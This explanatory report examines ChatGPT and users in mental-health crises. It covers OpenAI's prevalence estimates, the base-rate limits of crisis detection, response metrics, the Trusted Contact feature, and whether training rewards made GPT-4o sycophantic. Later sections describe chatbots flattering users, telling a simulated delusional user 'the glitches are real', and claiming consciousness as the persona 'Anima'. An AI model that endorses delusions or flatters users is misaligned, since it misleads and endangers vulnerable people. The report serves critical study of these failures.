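In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, released on 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of active users (about one in 1,400) and 0.01% of messages (one in 10,000) in a given week showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The share of users is higher because a person may send one worrying message among many ordinary ones.

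ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* worked out the number of people:

0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000

OpenAI assessed messages and no clinician examined the users, so this isn't a count of diagnoses. It also isn't a count of people harmed by ChatGPT, because it would include someone who was already psychotic and received a sensible answer, or someone whose illness had nothing to do with the chatbot.

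The estimate may also leave out some users with delusions. OpenAI's guidelines class an isolated delusion as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, and the 0.07% refers to emergencies. It might not include a user who calmly believed in a false mathematical discovery. The figure also covers a single week, so the number of people affected over a year would be higher unless the same users showed signs every week.

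Alongside that estimate, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the three percentages would count them more than once.

### Why detection is hard

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates considerably. Crises are rare, so even a small error rate among users who are not in crisis produces many false alarms.

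The following calculation is illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish error rates for its own system. Suppose that 0.07% of users are in crisis, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

- 700 are in crisis, of whom the detector flags 630 and misses 70;
- 999,300 are not in crisis, of whom the detector flags 9,993;
- the detector flags 10,623 people in total, and 630 ÷ 10,623 is about 6%.

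About 94% of the flagged users would therefore not be in crisis. With 800 million users, the detector would flag about 8.5 million people a week and miss 56,000 who were in crisis. For at least half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,600 users who were not in crisis.

A company could require stronger evidence before its detector flags a user, but it would then miss more people in crisis. The right balance depends on what happens after a flag. Routing a message to a more careful model has little effect on a user who is fine, so many false alarms may be acceptable. Telling a user's family that the user may be in danger is much more intrusive, which is a good reason to have a person check first.

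The same problem affects estimates of how common crises are. Anyone who simply counted this imaginary detector's flags would conclude that just over 1% of users were in crisis, 15 times the true share.

### How much the responses improved

OpenAI also published results for the GPT-5 update it had released on 3 October. More than 170 clinicians had contributed by writing model answers, analysing or rating responses, or giving general advice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user writes that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The new model acknowledges the fear, says clearly that no aircraft can do this, suggests ways to calm down, and recommends contacting a professional or a trusted friend.

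The headline claim was that inadequate responses had fallen by 65–80%. That range covers different subjects, and OpenAI's other results used different tests. The main ones bearing on delusions and emotional reliance were:

| Result | Models compared | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| 65% fewer inadequate responses | October GPT-5 and August GPT-5 | OpenAI's estimate for difficult mental-health conversations in real use |
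| 80% fewer inadequate responses | October GPT-5 and August GPT-5 | OpenAI's estimate for conversations in real use that suggested emotional reliance |
| 39% fewer undesired responses | October GPT-5 and GPT-4o | Clinicians' ratings of 677 responses in difficult mental-health conversations |
| Compliance up from 27% to 92% | October GPT-5 and August GPT-5 | Automated scoring of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations |

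"Inadequate" here means a response did not fully meet OpenAI's own guidelines. The 65% is a relative fall, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. A 65% fall would leave seven inadequate responses in every 100 if there had been 20 to begin with, and fewer than one if there had been two.

The 39% figure is the most useful for judging progress since the best-known cases, because it compares the new model with GPT-4o and relies on clinicians' judgements. But the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of responses across the subjects tested. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, thought the modest fall in bad responses showed OpenAI still had work to do.

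OpenAI said in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. This figure can't be combined with the later 65% fall, because the two come from different tests and conversations. Combining them would give a total improvement of about 74%, well above the clinicians' 39%.

The jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the improvement in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the model's safety report, explains that the company built the test around cases its existing models handled badly. The older model was therefore likely to score poorly.

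Some outside evidence supports the claim that the model improved. According to The New York Times, the MIT lab that had studied heavy users with OpenAI found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental-health crises. All these tests measure what the chatbot wrote, so they cannot show whether fewer people developed delusions or whether those who did recovered sooner.

### Test results since October 2025

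In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on difficult conversations involving mental health and emotional reliance. Early measurements from real use suggested a slight improvement on mental health, but with low statistical confidence.

OpenAI then built a test in which a simulated user responds to the chatbot's messages, so a long conversation can develop in different ways. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. This test is closer to how delusions develop than one that scores only the final reply in a fixed conversation, and their scores aren't comparable.

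In OpenAI's August 2026 safety report, *GPT-5.6*, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 on mental health and the previous ChatGPT model scored 0.991, which OpenAI considered comparable. The self-harm score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant decline, but OpenAI saw no increase in poor responses when it tried the model with real users.

The score of 0.981 applies to each message, so at that rate a conversation with 100 replies would contain about two that broke the policies. The test is deliberately difficult, so ordinary conversations should contain fewer. A single bad reply could still matter if it endorses a delusion, because in the chat logs of 19 users, a chatbot's earlier endorsements made later ones more likely.

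OpenAI also tried to help ChatGPT recognise danger that emerges gradually. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, introduced "safety summaries", which are short, temporary notes about worrying material in a user's earlier chats. In long single conversations, the rate of safe responses rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations, it rose by 39% and 52% respectively. This 39% is unrelated to the clinicians' ratings from October.

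Delusions often build up gradually too, but the May work did not cover them. OpenAI named biology and cybersecurity as areas where it might use similar methods next. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported further significant gains in handling conversations with implicit signs of self-harm or violence.

Newton had hoped OpenAI would publish new data within a year showing whether its changes had made the harms less common. None of the later results includes a new estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania.

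### Trusted Contact

One feature that could help adults, an emergency contact, was slow to arrive. In August 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI was considering a contact whom users could reach with one click, and an option for ChatGPT to alert that person in severe cases. In September, its story on the parental controls said the emergency contact "seems to have not materialized". The story suggested that alerts to parents might serve some of the same purpose, but those alerts could only help teenagers.

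In October, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Platformer that the company was still exploring ways to make it easier to message an emergency contact. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, promised the feature for adults. The company began introducing it, called Trusted Contact, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after first mentioning the idea.

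OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. An adult user names another adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept.
2. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests how to begin.
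3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It explains that self-harm came up and asks them to check in, but includes no part of the conversation.

In *ChatGPT's 'Trusted Contact' will alert loved ones of safety concerns*, Weatherbed (2026) described the feature for The Verge as an emergency contact for "mental health and safety concerns", but it sends an alert only if a user talks about self-harm. It would not send one for a user who stops sleeping and believes that they have broken the internet's encryption but does not mention self-harm.

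The user must also set up the feature in advance and can remove the contact at any time. Someone who comes to believe that their family is spying on them might do so. OpenAI's announcement came at launch, before there could be results showing whether the alerts bring help in time.

### The people who read conversations

By May 2026, OpenAI had described three situations in which people review conversations for safety: when an adult or teenager appears to be planning to harm others, when a teenager with a linked account may be at risk of self-harm, and when an adult with a Trusted Contact may be at risk of self-harm. In the first situation, reviewers can ban the user and may inform the police if they see an imminent threat. None of the three situations covers a person who is convinced that someone is following them but mentions no plan to hurt anyone.

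Reviewers may also struggle with the volume. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing material. If 0.15% of 800 million users show signs of suicidal planning each week, as OpenAI's figures indicate, that is 1.2 million people, or about 7,000 an hour. Trusted Contact's reviewers see only cases involving users who have signed up, so a one-hour target is more realistic, but no alert is sent for anyone else.

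*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked internal documents to report that people were also reading users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. One of these readers could see a message from someone in crisis without being responsible for responding to it.

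## Whether ChatGPT's design encouraged the harm

Critics of OpenAI claim that its training methods made ChatGPT sycophantic and that the company tolerated the sycophancy because it made people use ChatGPT more. The evidence for the claim about training is much stronger, and a good part of it comes from OpenAI.

### How training rewards agreement

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and a set of reward signals scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI, the signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

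A model can learn to flatter users without anyone at the company asking for it, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. Whether it does depends on how much of the reward comes from user approval. For example, if we invent some numbers, an honest answer might score 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If quality makes up 90% of the reward and approval 10%, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.86 to 0.72. If they count equally, the flattering answer does, 0.80 to 0.70.

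### How a false belief gains support

ChatGPT writes each reply by predicting what should follow the conversation so far. It can take into account only a limited amount of text, called the context window. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, note that the original ChatGPT's window held about 3,000 words, so a strange idea was soon no longer in it. GPT-4o's window was about 30 times larger. Some chatbots now also store memories, which carry personal details from one conversation into the next.

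A model adapts to the patterns in its context window. If the last hundred messages treat a theory as true, the model's next reply is more likely to do the same. The user reads that reply as confirmation and writes something bolder, which becomes part of the context for the next reply.

This can mislead a reasonable person. Suppose a user gives a theory a 1% chance of being true and thinks the chatbot judges theories correctly 80% of the time. Each endorsement should then multiply the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Five endorsements would move the odds from 99 to 1 against the theory to about 10 to 1 in its favour, or 91% confidence. But if the chatbot would have endorsed the theory whether or not it was true, its endorsements provide no evidence and the user should still be at 1%. Allan Brooks, who kept asking ChatGPT for a reality check, was collecting endorsements of this kind.

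### The April 2025 update

The update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It found that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. In an earlier post, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

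None of OpenAI's checks before release specifically measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later described that decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

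The New York Times investigation, which Khaleej Times reprinted, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users who tried the update, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users too much.

OpenAI described the version it restored as having "more balanced responses". According to the Times, this was a version from late March called GG, which Altman had also described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

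HH was in general use for only about four days, so it can't explain most of the known cases. Brooks's conversation, for example, began in May, after the rollback. The update is a well-documented example of how training produces sycophancy, but the model was also sycophantic before the update and after the rollback.

### Whether OpenAI had a reason to tolerate it

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, rejected the idea that OpenAI profits from compulsive use. He told Heath on The Verge's Decoder podcast in August 2025 that the company had no "particular incentive for you to maximize the time you spend" in the product. ChatGPT was free, he said, and people who liked it could subscribe. He said that when users called it their best or only friend, it felt like "a side effect" and not something he had wanted to build.

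Turley has a point about time, because a subscriber pays the same fee for one hour a month or a hundred, and long conversations use more computing power. But OpenAI has a reason to want people to return. Turley said ChatGPT had about 20 million subscribers, roughly 3% of its weekly users, and described the free users as a funnel for paid products. Someone who stops using ChatGPT is unlikely to start paying for it.

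The Times reports that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, which Turley said was controversial among staff. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokeswoman, told the Times that the company watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful. Turley's denial may therefore be accurate about minutes spent, but it leaves out return rates, the measure the company cared about.

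His description of the business is also out of date. He declined to rule out advertising in the interview, and AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced ads to its Free and Go plans in February 2026. A service that sells advertising usually earns more when people use it more, so OpenAI has a new incentive to increase use, though this cannot explain decisions it made in 2025.

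On the September episode of Decoder, The Verge's Hayden Field asked Kashmir Hill whether she believed companies that said users' attachment had surprised them. "If they are surprised, it surprises me," Hill said, because anyone who looked at how the heaviest users behaved would have noticed. She also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, as saying that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane "looks like another daily user."

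Yudkowsky's remark describes a real flaw in counting daily users, because the count does not distinguish Brooks in the middle of his crisis from a contented programmer. The flaw does not show that anyone at OpenAI saw the difference and ignored it. Hill did not accuse the company of wanting to harm people. She suspected it had not studied the effects enough, and suggested looking for users who spent eight hours a day on ChatGPT for three weeks and then vanished.

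OpenAI had some warnings. Its study with MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use did not necessarily cause these problems, since lonely or unwell people may use a chatbot more. Around 2020, OpenAI staff had also debated the risks of Replika, a companion app built on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her concerns were about vulnerable people relying on chatbots, and the Times does not report that she predicted delusions.

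The best evidence of commercial pressure comes from October 2025, when OpenAI already knew about the delusions. Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

It is fair to say that return rates helped OpenAI choose HH, the sycophantic April update, and that usage remained a priority after the harm was public. It is less clear that OpenAI knowingly accepted delusions for the sake of growth. Objections before HH's release were about its tone, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The October target also did not lead to another model like GPT-4o, since GPT-5.2, released that December, did well in an independent test of responses to delusions.

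### GPT-4o's removal and return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it kept GPT-4o for subscribers to its $200 Pro plan but withdrew it from most other users, many of whom were distressed. Heath read Turley some of their Reddit comments, including "I lost my friend overnight." Within days, OpenAI promised to restore the model for subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan.

Turley said OpenAI removed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT simpler, and that usage was growing well despite the complaints. If so, the company did not bring the model back to reverse a fall in usage. But he was speaking only about four days after the launch, and keeping vocal, paying customers happy would also be a commercial reason to bring it back.

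The users who wanted GPT-4o back had a reasonable case. Many found GPT-5 cold, and people can be attached to a chatbot without having delusions about it. Hill had interviewed a woman who was in love with a ChatGPT persona but knew it was not real. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model. Most people who preferred GPT-4o's manner had presumably come to no harm, and they objected to losing it over harm to others.

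Hill put the opposing view on Decoder, citing someone who had compared GPT-4o to a car still sold without seat belts after everyone had learned that they save lives. OpenAI kept offering GPT-4o for six months after admitting that the model had sometimes missed signs of delusion, although the company began routing some sensitive messages to other models during that time.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users revolted again, and that OpenAI estimated 0.1% of them still chose the model every day. With 800 million users, that is 800,000 people.

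Developers could still build GPT-4o into their own products, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes supporters still campaigning in October 2026 under the name Keep4o. One proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so people could run it themselves. OpenAI's routing and alerts would not cover those copies.

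### A test with a simulated user

If design matters, different models should respond differently to the same delusional user. Nicholls and colleagues tested this in the study behind 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. In a September 2025 conversation with GPT-5 Instant, a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot's replies gave its name as Anima and described it as conscious. OpenAI had introduced GPT-5 as less sycophantic, so replacing GPT-4o had not solved the problem by then.

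The researchers then gave five models the same test messages, including one in which Lee says he wants to stop his psychiatric medication. Each model received the messages with no earlier conversation, with the first 50 turns of Lee's conversation, or with all 116. The models all continued the same transcript, which made the comparison fair, although 404 Media's article could give the impression that each model held its own long conversation with Lee.

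Human raters scored each response from 0 to 3 on several behaviours, without knowing which model had written it. The risk score is the average of the ratings for accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user to act on it and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score covers challenging the delusion, showing concern, recommending outside help and calming the user.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer conversation |
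|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change; risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns, then levelled off |

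Given the full conversation, GPT-4o reassured Lee that "the glitches are real" when he wondered whether he was unwell. GPT-5.2 refused to write his family a letter presenting the simulation as fact and instead drafted one asking for their support.

OpenAI had warned in 2025 that safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini fit that warning, but Claude and GPT-5.2 became more cautious once they had more evidence that Lee was ill, so chatbots' safeguards do not inevitably weaken as a conversation goes on.

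The study is also relevant to the dispute over GPT-4o's personality, because raters scored warmth separately and gave GPT-4o the lowest average of the five models. Claude was warmest when given the full conversation, and it still scored well on safety in that condition. Companies may therefore be able to make a chatbot that is both warm and safe. However, the researchers used the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o, and later versions were more sycophantic and encouraged stronger attachment.

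*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) fairly criticises the study for testing only five models and for letting the researcher adapt Lee's messages during the conversation. Its objection that AI was not an object of the delusion is harder to accept, because Anima claimed to be conscious and became central to Lee's beliefs.

### A test with real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replaced the invented user with excerpts from the chats of 18 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them. They gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and recorded its reply. They left that reply out of the conversation when they moved to the next message in the original chat. Another language model checked the replies for 16 behaviours, including endorsing delusions, flattery and claims of love.

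GPT-4o showed the behaviours that the researchers class as delusional in about 50% of its replies. The figure was 32% for GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and 16% for the newer GPT-5.4. This suggests the problem was worse in GPT-4o than in its predecessor, which supports the claim about training. Sycophancy improved less. GPT-5.4 scored about 21%, roughly the same as GPT-4 Turbo. The excerpts came from harmful conversations, so none of these rates applies to ordinary use.

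GPT-5.4 did worse when the researchers added earlier messages from the same chats, which complicates the encouraging finding from Lee's conversation. An extra 100 messages raised its rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after allowing for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. With 350 extra messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%.

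The studies used different models and measures, so they do not directly contradict each other. Their results may differ because Lee's symptoms escalated plainly over 116 turns, making them easier for a model to detect. Real chats are often longer and may mix signs of illness with everyday matters. Newer models can resist a delusion in a long conversation, but not reliably.

### What these tests leave out

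A researcher was playing Lee, so the replies could not make him more or less deluded. A real user might take a firm answer as a betrayal and switch to a more agreeable chatbot, or might close the app and talk to a friend.

*DelusionEval* uses messages that real people wrote in response to the original chatbot, so nobody knows what they would have written if GPT-5.4 had answered instead. Ms. A, the patient in the San Francisco case report, found GPT-5 harder to manipulate but still relapsed.

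Both studies also tested the models through the interface for software developers. The ChatGPT app adds its own instructions and stored memories, so Moore and colleagues think their test may understate the problem in some real settings. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two kinds of access because researchers rarely test the apps people use.

### The states' lawsuits

State governments have also raised the issue of design. Moore and colleagues note that 42 US states demanded that AI companies protect users from sycophancy and "delusional outputs". Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

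The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about how safe ChatGPT was, particularly for children. The harms they list include delusions that the chatbot allegedly encouraged, dangerous medical advice, and failures to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI calls its protections for younger users "industry-leading" and says it wants to work with the states on rules for all AI companies.

No court has ruled on these allegations. The states may not need to prove why ChatGPT was sycophantic in order to show that OpenAI misled people about safety, so even if they win, it could remain unclear whether the company tolerated the behaviour for the sake of growth.
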